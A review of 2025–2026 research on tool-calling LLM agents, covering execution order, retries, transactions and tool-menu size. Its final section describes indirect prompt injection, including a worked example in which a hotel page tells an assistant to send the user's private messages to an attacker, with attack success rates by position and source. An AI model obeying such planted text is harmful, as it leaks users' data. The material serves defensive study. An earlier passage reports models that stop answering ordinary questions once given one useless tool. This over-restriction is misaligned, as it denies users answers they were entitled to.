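Replanning was the weakest area for every model in the study. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score in the table, but its replanning score was about half as high. Completion rates don't show most of these differences because a model with a poor plan can often reach the goal by making extra calls. Qwen3 8B completed 91% of the tasks, but its efficiency score implies that its successful runs took, on average, at least about three times as many rounds as necessary.

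A language model awarded 13 of the 15 marks, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable. Its marks matched human ones exactly in 81% of the cases that Guan and colleagues checked, and a different judge model gave similar overall scores.

They also compared error types in two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both had their lowest diagnosis scores on redundant calls (31.9 and 69.3 on the easier cases). A redundant call usually works, so no error message reveals it. It only wastes some time and tokens if it reads data, but if it makes a booking, the user may pay for two rooms.

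### Effects that land in the wrong order

Even if a model lists its calls in the right order, the application may not carry them out in that order. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, demonstrated this with ToolNode, the component that runs tool calls in the popular agent framework LangGraph. Suppose the model writes the hotel booking and the email to Priya in one turn, with the booking first:

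1. ToolNode starts both calls together, using a Python function called `asyncio.gather`.
2. Each action takes effect when its own tool finishes. If the booking takes four seconds and the email takes one, the email goes out first.
3. After both calls finish, `gather` returns their results in the order in which the model wrote the calls.
4. The context therefore shows the booking followed by the email, although the actions happened the other way round.

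If the hotel then turns out to be full, Priya has already received a false confirmation.

Khan tested this with a task that needed five steps in a fixed order: create a database, set up its structure, load data, build a search index and open the system to live traffic. The prompt did not ask for parallel calls. GPT-4o mini put several calls in one turn in all 30 trials, and the calls took effect out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 put several calls in one turn in 3 of 30 trials, and they took effect out of order in 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 made only one call at a time in all 60 turns, under two versions of the prompt.

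The risk of calls taking effect out of order rises quickly with the number of calls. If delays are unrelated to the intended order, n calls finish in the right order with probability 1/n!, which is 50% for two calls and less than 1% for five. In Khan's test, GPT-4o mini's calls took effect out of order in 4 of 12 turns with two calls and in all 18 turns with five.

ToolNode and the models' calls were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays. The 22 failures in 30 trials therefore show that the fault exists but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. When all the tools had the same delay, no calls took effect out of order. In all 33 turns with several calls, the results appeared in the order in which the model had written the calls, so neither the model nor a developer reading the transcript could have seen the problem.

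The difference came from how the models tend to call tools. A developer who tested this task with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have found no fault, and switching to GPT-4o mini would have introduced one without any change to the application. Recent Claude models usually make parallel calls, so Haiku 4.5 may have detected that these steps depended on one another, but it might not do so on another task.

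Khan's remedy was to run the calls in the order written, starting each only after the previous one had finished. Effects had occurred out of order in 24 of the 33 turns with several calls, and with this change they did so in none. Running calls in sequence is slower, since five independent two-second calls take ten seconds instead of about two. An application can limit the delay by making only dependent calls wait, as in ParaAgent's layers, provided that the dependency graph is correct.

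Running calls in order can help when a later call depends on a state that an earlier call creates, but not when it needs a value that the earlier call returns, because the model wrote all the arguments before seeing any results. The application also has to stop when a step fails. Otherwise, it will send the confirmation even if it couldn't book the room.

### When something else changes the data

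An agent can also act on information that has changed since the agent read it. Khan gives an invented example in which an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While the agent spends several seconds writing a flight request, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight tool works correctly, but it books the flight for 14 June, which is now the wrong day.

How much an outdated value matters depends on the task. In a test on sorting support tickets by priority, replacing the old value with the current one changed the model's decision in 150 of 200 cases. But Khan's program found no cases of this error in 600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Few of those systems had data that one agent could change while another was using it, so the danger is mainly in systems that do.

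Locking the data during each call does not prevent conflicts between agents, because the agent releases the lock before the model decides what to do next. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), four simulated agents worked on the same shop orders, with some trying to cancel an order and others to change its address. Locking each call left 4.9 conflicts per run, about the same as no protection (5.0). Locking the whole task prevented the conflicts but added an average wait of 112 milliseconds and delayed agents working on unrelated orders.

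The Atomix system instead checks whether anything the agent read has changed before making the agent's actions final. If something has changed, the agent tries again with the new data. In tests by Atomix's developers, this left no conflicts in 100 runs and added no measurable wait. Much of the saving comes from not holding a lock while waiting for the model to respond, which took about 700 milliseconds in runs with real calls to GPT-4o mini.

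### When a timeout hides a success

Suppose an agent sends a request to book a hotel room. The hotel's system reserves the room, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the application reports a timeout. The agent then sends the request again, and the hotel reserves a second room. This time the confirmation arrives, so the transcript shows one failure followed by one success, but the user has two bookings.

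A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes three other ways a tool's response can mislead an agent. A change may take time to become visible, so an immediate check misses it. A tool may complete only part of an action. Someone else may have changed the data, so an action that was valid a moment ago fails.

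The proposed remedy is to check the outcome before retrying. After an unclear response, the application waits briefly and then looks for the intended result, such as a reservation in the user's name for the right nights. If it finds one, it reports success. If it can confirm that none exists, it resends the request. If the outcome is still unclear, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the application repeats the request. A service that supports these keys can recognise the repeat and avoid carrying out the action twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the details of the action and a rounded time, then send the same key with every attempt. If an application recomputed the key for each retry, the later time might produce a different key, and the service could carry out the action again.

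They tested the method in a simulation with Gemini Flash-Lite and two office tasks, running each setting 25 times. The table shows how often a run contained at least one duplicate action:

| Task | Fault level | Blind retry | Check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
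| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

Duplicates fell in every setting, though the reductions for activating a customer at low and medium fault levels could be due to chance. The blind-retry figures don't measure how often agents make this mistake naturally, because the agent was instructed to retry without checking and leave out the keys.

The high figures roughly match a simple calculation. At the high fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after the application had sent it. If three actions all take effect and the agent repeats each one that times out, the chance of at least one duplicate is 1 − 0.65³, or 73%. A moderate fault rate can therefore spoil most tasks that involve several changes.

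Retrying was not clearly worthwhile even after a check. In a separate run of the customer task, agents completed about 58% of attempts when they retried blindly, 80% when they checked without retrying, and 72% when they checked before retrying. The difference between the last two is too small to show that retrying does harm, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the check. Someone also has to write a check for each kind of action, and a careless check may accept a half-finished result, such as an invoice that exists but has the wrong amount.

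### Holding actions back and cancelling them

When a task needs several actions, one may fail after others have succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight fails, the hotel and car are no longer useful and the email would be false. Atomix therefore groups such actions into a transaction and treats them according to how easily it can reverse them:

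- It runs reversible actions, such as reservations, immediately. If the transaction fails, it cancels them, starting with those that depend on others. This is called compensation.
- It delays changes to local files and similar data until the whole transaction is ready, and discards them if the transaction fails.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the transaction is ready. In the meantime, it tells the agent that the action is in a queue.

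The commit is the moment when the system makes all the actions final. Holding an action until the commit works well at the end of a chain, but it can block a later step that needs the action's result. For example, an agent may need the receipt number from a bank transfer to complete a form, but it can't get that number while the transfer is queued.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared methods on 500 attempts in which the agent asked to send an email but the transaction then failed. Atomix sent no emails. Compensation alone sent 400, because cancelling other actions cannot recall a message, and a system with no protection sent all 500. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed about 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. In a control test where the transactions succeeded, every method delivered all 500 emails.

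Atomix's advantage was less clear when the goal was only to finish a task despite faults. It completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without duplicates or leftover changes when each call had a 30% chance of a fault. A method that restores a saved checkpoint and continues from there completed 16, and the other six methods completed at most 2. But restoring a checkpoint can repeat an outside action, and in the email test that method sent 200 of the 500 invalid messages.

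The extra computation was negligible, at less than 8 microseconds per step. Labelling the tools correctly is a larger burden. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. When they understated what a tool could affect, conflicts occurred in 66 of 200 trials.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that edit files and run commands. The system makes local changes in a private copy of the user's files, which the agent can read as it works, and puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox. At the end, it checks the changes and outgoing actions together, then either commits or discards them.

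Chen and colleagues measured how Cordon affected running time on 45 workflows that they had designed to include risky actions. Without Cordon, the average workflow took 25.6 seconds. With Cordon and a policy of approving every risky request, it took 31.4 seconds (22.7% longer), including the wait for approval. With a policy of rejecting risky requests, it took 23.6 seconds (7.5% less), largely because rejected workflows stopped early, so this reduction would not apply to work that the user wants finished.

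Cordon did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, scores went from 87.5% to 90.0% and stayed at 100%.

Cordon's private copy of the files also made recovery fast. In 15 trials with failed work, Chen and colleagues found that Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.2 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. When they restored files with Git, a common version-control program, the task could never continue, because Git did not remove new files it was not tracking. Adding a clean-up command fixed this in 12 of the 15 trials. However, Cordon copies the files before running a command, so commands take longer to start in larger projects.

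### Irreversible effects

These systems can cancel an action before it leaves their control, but afterwards they can only try to repair the consequences. The possibilities for the trip example differ from one action to the next:

| Action | Whether the agent can undo it | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a local file | Yes, if the old version still exists | Work in a private copy |
| Reserve a refundable flight | Yes, by cancelling in time | Reserve it, and cancel if another step fails |
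| Book a room with a cancellation fee | Partly, since the fee is lost | Complete the free checks first |
| Send an email | No | Hold it until the other steps succeed |
| Transfer money | Not reliably, since the recipient may have to return it | Hold it, and check the outcome before any retry |

Cancelling a flight reservation does not undo all of its effects, even when cancelling is free. The airline has seen the reservation, and another customer may have failed to get the seat in the meantime. Disclosing information is also irreversible. A page request can send out private text in the web address, so a system that labels page requests as harmless would let such a disclosure through immediately.

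Holding actions back also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will succeed together. Suppose the assistant has to transfer a deposit and then email a signed contract. A system can hold both until everything else is ready, but it still has to release one before the other. If the transfer succeeds and the email keeps failing, the approach described by Mohammadi and colleagues can only retry a limited number of times, then stop and record what went through. Avoiding the problem would require the bank and the email service to let the agent prepare both actions first and confirm them afterwards, which most outside services do not support.

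## Choosing from a large set of installed tools

The assistant in the trip example has about 40 tools installed and uses four of them. The others can still affect its work if the application puts their descriptions in the context. The model's menu is the set of tools it can see at a given step, which may be the whole tool pool or a selection from it.

Descriptions take up space before the agent does anything. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical description at about 200 tokens, but some are much longer. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up that Anthropic documented, in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. At those rates, the assistant's 40 tools would need between 8,000 and 38,000 tokens.

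Some installed tools may be easy to confuse. For example, a user with a work calendar and a family calendar may have a separate tool for reading events from each. Other tools are needed for the task but only at a later step, such as the email tool when the agent hasn't yet found the recipient's address. A supplier can also write a tool's description to make the agent more likely to choose it, so tool selection affects security as well as reliability.

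### Distractors in maths problems

A controlled test adds unneeded tools, called distractors, while keeping the task and the needed tools the same. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of published maths solutions into 12,369 small Python tools. They gave models the tools needed for each problem, then added 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors at five levels of similarity to those tools. The levels ranged from random tools from other branches of mathematics to tools that shared keywords with the needed ones. Each larger set of distractors included all the smaller ones.

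The table shows accuracy with five random distractors from the same branch of mathematics as the problem.

| Model | Needed tools only | With five distractors | Problems where it called a tool, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 86.2% |

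Five distractors made little difference to these models. Llama 3 8B did worse, with its accuracy falling from 23.7% to 15.8% on problems where it called a tool. The scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weak evidence about choosing tools, because both models usually solved the problem without one. Claude 4.6 is a better test because it called tools on about two thirds of the problems, and its score fell by only 0.6 points.

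Adding more distractors did not steadily lower accuracy either. On problems with four dependent steps, GPT-4o mini scored 83% with no distractors. It scored 78% with 5 of the most similar distractors, 76% with 10, 79% with 20 and 85% with 50. Problem length affected accuracy far more. Without distractors, the model's accuracy fell from 88% on two-step problems to 60% on six-step ones and 33% on seven-step ones.

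Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors make long problems even harder. The evidence for this is thin. Nearly all the scores for the two longest groups are multiples of one fifteenth or one seventh, which suggests that the groups had only about 15 and 7 problems. The effect of similarity also varied by model. Of the problems that each model solved with the needed tools alone, Qwen2.5 7B still solved 94% with the least similar distractors and 87% with the most similar, while Llama 3 8B solved 66% and 73%.

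### Long menus and short response limits

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with larger tool menus on tasks they could solve only with tools. The tasks used invented business records, and one asked whether to escalate an overdue case. The menu grew from 8 tools to 128 and always included the needed ones. Each added tool was nearly identical to a needed one but covered a different workspace, region or collection, and the request contained enough information to tell them apart.

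The study covered 21 configurations, each a model with a particular provider and settings. The larger menu lowered success by 12.3 percentage points on average, even though the test software used the answer key to cut the menu down to the needed tools after the agent's first correct call, which a real application could not do. When all 128 tools stayed visible, success fell by 17.5 points.

Choosing the wrong tool accounted for less than half of the 12.3-point loss. The test software allowed 1,024 tokens per response, including reasoning for many models, and ended the task if a response reached that limit. With 128 tools, 411 attempts ended this way, 391 of them before the agent had called a tool. Where providers reported reasoning separately, 120 of the 171 first responses that ran out of tokens contained only reasoning.

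Xu, Dong and colleagues then repeated the test on eight configurations with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The last two columns show how many points the success rate changed when the menu grew from 8 tools to 128.

| Model | Attempts that hit the 1,024-token limit, with 128 tools | Change in success, 1,024-token limit | Change in success, 16,384-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69.8% | −61.8 | −2.8 |
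| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9% | −62.8 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4% | −46.5 | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5% | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9% | −29.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6% | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.5% | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | −3.1 | −2.1 |

For the first six models, the average loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. In a separate trial, a limit of 4,096 tokens helped much less, because the two heavily affected models still ran out of tokens in 20% to 25% of attempts with the larger menu.

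A developer who relied on error labels would have misread these failures. The grader attributed 849 failures to tool selection, but the agent had made no call in any of them, and in 838 it had hit the response limit.

The token limit does not explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points, although it hit the limit in only 0.7% of attempts with the larger menu. GPT-5.6 Luna never hit the limit in the main test and did slightly better with the larger menu, but it lost 16.7 points when all 128 tools stayed visible. No trial combined a higher limit with a menu that stayed at full size, so it is unclear whether more tokens would have prevented that loss. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol lost nothing under either arrangement.

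As a check, Xu, Dong and colleagues tested 12 configurations on 32 scenarios in ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark, and found a smaller effect on success. Showing every tool, instead of only those chosen for the scenario, lowered success by 2.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 0.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The increase in token use was much clearer, averaging 16,916 tokens. Adding just ten distractors changed success by half a point and used 5,322 extra tokens.

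### Questions that need no tool

A single useless tool can stop some models from answering questions they would otherwise get right. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 questions they could answer from memory. Without tools, the models got 98.2% right. With one related but useless tool available, such as a calculator for definite integrals when the question asked for an indefinite one, they got 63.5% right.

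The models often failed without calling the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of questions. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 38.0%, and it called the tool on 76% of questions, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its errors. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected.

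A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%, but such instructions made models somewhat less likely to use a tool when they needed it. A single tool caused these losses, so keeping the pool small would not have prevented them. The models are older than most in *ToolBottleneckBench*, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When tasks with more tools are also harder

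Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested agents that could either click and type in ordinary desktop programs or call tools from a set of 158. They grouped the tasks by how many of the tools would make the task more efficient, and Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy dropped sharply in the groups with the most such tools. Those tasks also tended to be longer and more complicated, so the drop may not be an effect of having many tools to choose from.

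Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy also fell across the same groups without tools, which confirms that the tasks were getting harder. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, having tools raised its success rate from 0% with clicking and typing alone to 16.7%.

A separate test with Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the tasks the same and changed only which tools the model was shown. The application normally showed just the tools for the program in use. When it showed all 158, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. The drop came entirely from tasks where tools could help. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop to the long tool descriptions, which they say made the model less inclined to use tools.

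Shuffling the order of the descriptions raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, so small differences in this test are unreliable. But shuffling changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on the tasks where tools could help, so the 6.9-point loss on those tasks is more convincing.

### Showing only the next useful tool

An application can keep a large pool and still show the model a small menu. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, developed a filter that uses a contract for each tool, listing the inputs it requires and the outputs it produces. Suppose the user asks the assistant to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm:

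1. The filter starts with what the agent knows, which is the date, a description of the event and the new time. The goal is an updated event.
2. It finds every tool whose required inputs are already known and works out what the agent would know after running each one.
3. It repeats this from each new state, trying shorter sequences first, until one reaches the goal. Here the shortest sequence is to search for the event, which produces its identifier, and then to update the event, which requires that identifier.
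4. It shows the model only the search tool. The update tool cannot run yet, and the tools for creating and deleting events are not part of the sequence.
5. The model writes the arguments and the application runs the search. The identifier is now known, so the filter repeats the process and shows only the update tool.

Babu and Iyer compared this with other menus on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, using 100 simulated tools and four models.

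| Menu | Tools shown per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose inputs are known | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool in that sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

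The 99% score shows that the filter planned well, but not that the models chose well, because they had only one tool to choose from. The filter could plan the whole task because it had accurate contracts and a precise statement of the goal, which ordinary requests do not include.

The improvement over the full menu also came from only two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94% and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview from 83% to 100%. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with all 100 tools visible. For Sonnet 4, the main benefit was a drop from 24,858 to 1,819 tokens per task.

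Showing agents fewer tools did not guarantee better choices. Agents completed only 65% of tasks when a filter limited them to tools whose inputs were available, compared with 83% when they saw all 100 tools. The filter should never hide the next tool an agent needs, because that tool's inputs should always be available. However, the remaining options may have been misleading without the others. For example, a model that can't see the tool for updating an appointment may create a new appointment instead.

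### When a filter hides a needed tool

The keyword filters could also remove the right tool, which even a capable model then couldn't call. This may partly explain why they did worse than the full menu. In another part of *ToolBottleneckBench*, a program selected 16 tools from a pool of 2,048. When it matched words in the request, the selection contained all the needed tools 19.4% of the time. When it first chose the relevant service and then ranked that service's tools, this rose to 77.8%.

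Enlarging a tool library can make retrieval harder, even if the model still sees only a few tools at a time. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) expanded a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 while retrieving only a few for each step. GPT-4o's accuracy on chemistry problems fell from 63.8% to 57.8%, but Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 25.6% to 28.6%. The researchers suggest that retrieval can return similar tools instead of the right one.

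A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it gives the model more to choose from. Repantis and colleagues measured this with requests from ToolBench, a large collection of tools, using 50 candidates per request. A list of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of requests, and a list of 20 for 77.3%. The researchers also trained a program to adjust the list's length based on how well the candidates matched the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool from these lists 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% from lists of five.

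That comparison appears to count only requests where the right tool was on the list, so it leaves out failures that happen because a short list omits the right tool. On ToolBench, the variable-length lists contained the right tool slightly less often than lists of five (61.9% compared with 64.7%).

A filter is safer if the agent has a fallback when it doesn't find the right tools. When Babu and Iyer's filter found no sequence that reached the goal, it showed no tools and the task failed. They suggest that a real application could ask the user for clarification or run a broader search. A model that can search the pool itself, as Anthropic's search feature allows, can also try again if the first results are unsuitable.

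### Whether to keep the pool small

Removing tools that an agent never needs is a sensible default because it saves tokens and carries little risk. But the evidence does not support a universal limit on the number of tools. Some recent models handled 128 similar tools with no loss in performance, while others did much worse, often because they ran out of tokens before making a call. A developer can test whether a large set hurts their model by running the same tasks with all the tools and with fewer, and by checking how often responses reach the token limit.

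When an agent needs many different tools over time, removing them would make some tasks impossible. A menu of tools that changes with the task is more useful for such an agent than a small fixed set, provided it can ask for more. The security principle of least privilege is another reason to remove unneeded tools, and it applies even if the agent never confuses one tool with another.

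## Hidden instructions when several results share one context

After an agent calls its tools, their results share one context, and an attacker may have written some of that text. Kim and colleagues treat the variety of an agent's outside sources as a risk in itself, because each source gives attackers another way in.

### From the hotel's page to the email

Suppose the hotel's page includes a passage addressed to AI assistants, telling them to add the user's recent messages to any email about the booking and copy it to an outside address. The attack then takes four steps:

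1. The model writes three calls in its first turn, to search the mailbox, read the calendar and fetch the page. It has not seen the page yet, so the attacker has no influence on these calls.
2. The application runs the calls and adds all three results to the context. The private messages and the attacker's passage are now in the same text.
3. The model writes the email call. If it ignores the passage, it sends Priya the plan. If it obeys, it adds private text to the message and the attacker's address to the recipients.
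4. The application sends the email. The call has the right format, and the user did ask for an email, so a simple validity check finds nothing wrong.

The mailbox supplies the private text and the email tool carries it out, so the attack depends on the agent having both.

Priya still receives the plan, and the user may not notice that anything else happened. *SecPO* (2026), a different paper from the similarly named *SecOPD*, examined 140 successful injection attacks on a model it had trained to resist them. In 75 of them, the model also completed the user's task. In one case, the model repaired a Python environment as the user had asked, but also wrote an unrelated program that used weak cryptography, following an instruction in a project's README file.

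### What a poisoned result can change

A model writes parallel calls before it reads any of their results, so a poisoned result cannot alter the other calls in its own batch. This is an inference from how the agent loop works, and it would hold even for a model that readily follows hidden instructions. The table applies it to the trip example.

| How the agent makes the calls | Written before the model reads the hotel's page | Planned calls written afterwards |
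|---|---|---|
| Three reads in one turn | Mailbox, calendar, hotel's page | Email |
| One at a time, hotel's page first | Hotel's page | Mailbox, calendar, email |
| One at a time, hotel's page last | Mailbox, calendar, hotel's page | Email |

If the agent reads the hotel's page first, the attacker can influence what it looks for in the mailbox, for example by turning a search for the workshop invitation into a search for password-reset messages. With parallel calls, the model writes the mailbox search before it reads the page, so the page can't change that search. An agent that makes one call at a time gets the same protection if it reads the untrusted page last.

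The protection is limited because the model can still add calls it had not planned. After reading the three results, it could search the mailbox again for the password messages and send them to the attacker. It could also send the attacker whatever the first search returned, without reading anything more.

Every later turn is also exposed, because the poisoned result normally stays in the context. *CoDeL* (2026) defines attack latency as the number of turns between the instruction becoming readable and the agent's first departure from the user's task. A language model identifies the departure by comparing the run with a clean one. A test that covers only the next call would miss any attack that takes effect later.

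An instruction that the model ignores at first may still be dangerous. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*Where You Inject Matters*, 2026) examined attacks that failed although the agent had read the instruction. GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 81.3% of these cases, openly refused it in only 0.7%, and tried to obey but failed in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused in 33.2%. When an agent ignores an instruction without mentioning it, the user gets no warning. If the user of the trip assistant later asks it to pay the hotel's deposit, the attacker's passage may still be in the context, and the assistant could follow it then.

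Two kinds of tool use complicate the rule about batches. Some tools, such as web page summarisers, contain their own language model, which could follow the hidden instructions before the agent receives any result. In programmatic calling, a program can copy text from one result into a later call without passing it through the agent's model. The model cannot follow the hidden instructions at that point, but false data from the page can still reach the next tool.

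### How far into the task the instruction arrives

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how attack success depends on which tool call returns a hidden instruction. The May 2026 study used 20 tasks, such as summarising a financial report, each with a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi put the instruction in the result of one call at a time. An attack succeeded if the agent passed the attacker's target, such as an email address, to a tool that could act on it.

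The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with 20 trials for each position.

| Call that returned the instruction | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval | Trials where the agent got that far | Success among those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (60%) | 39% to 78% | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 (20%) | 8% to 42% | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 (10%) | 3% to 30% | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 0% to 16% | 4 | 0% |
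| Fifth | 0 | 0% to 16% | 1 | 0% |

The intervals are wide, and the only statistically clear drop between neighbouring positions is from the first call to the second. The simple explanation is that the agent often finished before making the second call. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent read the calendar and answered, so it never called the contact tool that would have returned the instruction.

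The zeros for the fourth and fifth calls are very weak evidence about longer tasks. None of the 20 tasks needed more than three tools, so the agent reached those positions only when it made extra calls, which happened in five of 40 trials. An agent whose task required five calls would read the fifth result every time.

Success also fell among the trials where the agent read the instruction, from 67% at the first call to 29% at the third. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results make a late instruction seem out of place. But the figures come from 18 and 7 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. The tasks where the agent made a third call may also differ from the others.

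Some details of Rashidi's study make the results for later positions harder to interpret. One of the two successes at the third position came from an agent that called the third tool out of order. In five combinations of task and position, a software fault kept the instruction out of the result, and Rashidi counted these as cases where the agent never reached the instruction. Rashidi also used LangGraph, a framework in which Khan found that GPT-4o mini often makes several calls in one turn, so some "second" results may have reached the model together with the first.

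Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the instructions in 20 trials at each of the five positions, partly because it often avoided using tools. When the first call would have returned the instruction, Haiku made no calls in 9 of 20 trials and so never saw it. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not obey. That is evidence of resistance, but zero successes in 11 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%. Rashidi warns that more attacks might succeed in a deployment that forced Haiku to use its tools.

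Changing the agent's turn limit made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini obeyed an instruction in the first result in 60% of trials with a limit of three or five turns and in 65% with a limit of seven, a difference of one trial. The rates for the second and third results were 20% and 10% under all three limits. Most agents finished before the limit could affect them, so these trials don't show whether it affects the safety of long-running agents.

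Rashidi proposes checking the first tool result as a low-overhead defence, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks came through it. That share depends on the study having placed the instruction equally often at each position, but an attacker who knew about the check would choose the second result instead. In file-reading tasks, attacks through the second result succeeded in three of four trials, and Rashidi recommends checking at least the first two results for such tasks.

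### Whether order matters once the agent has read the instruction

To test the effect of order more directly, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one office task with four sources: a code review, a team chat, a wiki page and an issue ticket. They wrote versions of the request for all 24 possible reading orders. For each order, they placed the hidden instruction in each source in turn, with five attack goals and three positions within the text, for a total of 1,440 runs. They calculated the attack success rate only from runs where the agent had read the instruction, so runs that ended before then could not falsely lower it.

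| When the agent read the poisoned source | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4% to 10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9% to 6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4% to 8.7% |
| Last | 4.9% | 3.0% to 7.9% |

The rates do not decline steadily, and their intervals overlap. The test is much larger than Rashidi's and controls the order better, but it covers only one task and one model, which rarely followed the hidden instructions. With rates this low, the test could miss a real difference of a few points.

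In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions in tasks that averaged nearly 16 steps. Attacks succeeded more often when the instruction was in the earliest place the agent would encounter it than when it was in the second earliest or a random place. But moving the instruction also changed which piece of data contained it, so timing may not be the only cause. An early instruction also has more remaining turns in which to take effect.

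*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable when the instruction appeared late, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable when it appeared early. Together, the studies don't show that a late result is safer once the agent has read it. The clearest benefit of a late position is that the agent may finish before reading the result.

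### Which result carries the instruction

In some of Guo and colleagues' other tests, the type of source mattered more than the reading order. GPT-4o obeyed the same instruction in 55% to 64% of cases when it came from a web page or review, depending on the kind of attack, and in 19% to 36% when it came from an email. GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions in a project's documentation files 2.6 times as often as instructions in its code or data files.

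The pattern varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to hidden instructions in calendar entries and shared documents than to those in web pages. A developer therefore can't use one model's results to predict which sources another model will be less vulnerable to.

An instruction's position within a single result also matters for some models. GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a result, compared with 39.5% at the start. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller gap on office tasks (5.7% and 2.3%) and almost none on coding tasks (13.0% and 12.6%). Mou and colleagues also found that attacks worked better in the later fields of a tool's response. Models might similarly be more likely to follow instructions in the last result of a parallel batch, because it is closest to the model's next decision, but none of these studies tested that.

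Harmless results could also make an agent less likely to obey a poisoned one. Guo and colleagues grouped coding tasks by how many smaller jobs they contained. GPT-5.4 obeyed 23.8% of the hidden instructions it read in tasks with one job, 12.2% in tasks with two or three, and 10.7% in tasks with four or five. If the extra results caused this drop, then q, the baseline's chance of obeying any one poisoned result, would fall as the context grows. But the groups contained different tasks, so the extra results may not be the cause.

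An attacker who controls several results has several chances to succeed. Rashidi found that 15 of the 20 tasks had at least one position where the attack succeeded, and estimates a 75% success rate if every result carried the instruction. The independent baseline predicts a similar figure of 71%, calculated from success rates of 60%, 20% and 10% as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9. Both figures are estimates, because no trial had more than one poisoned result. In a real run, the first instruction might make the model more or less likely to follow the second.

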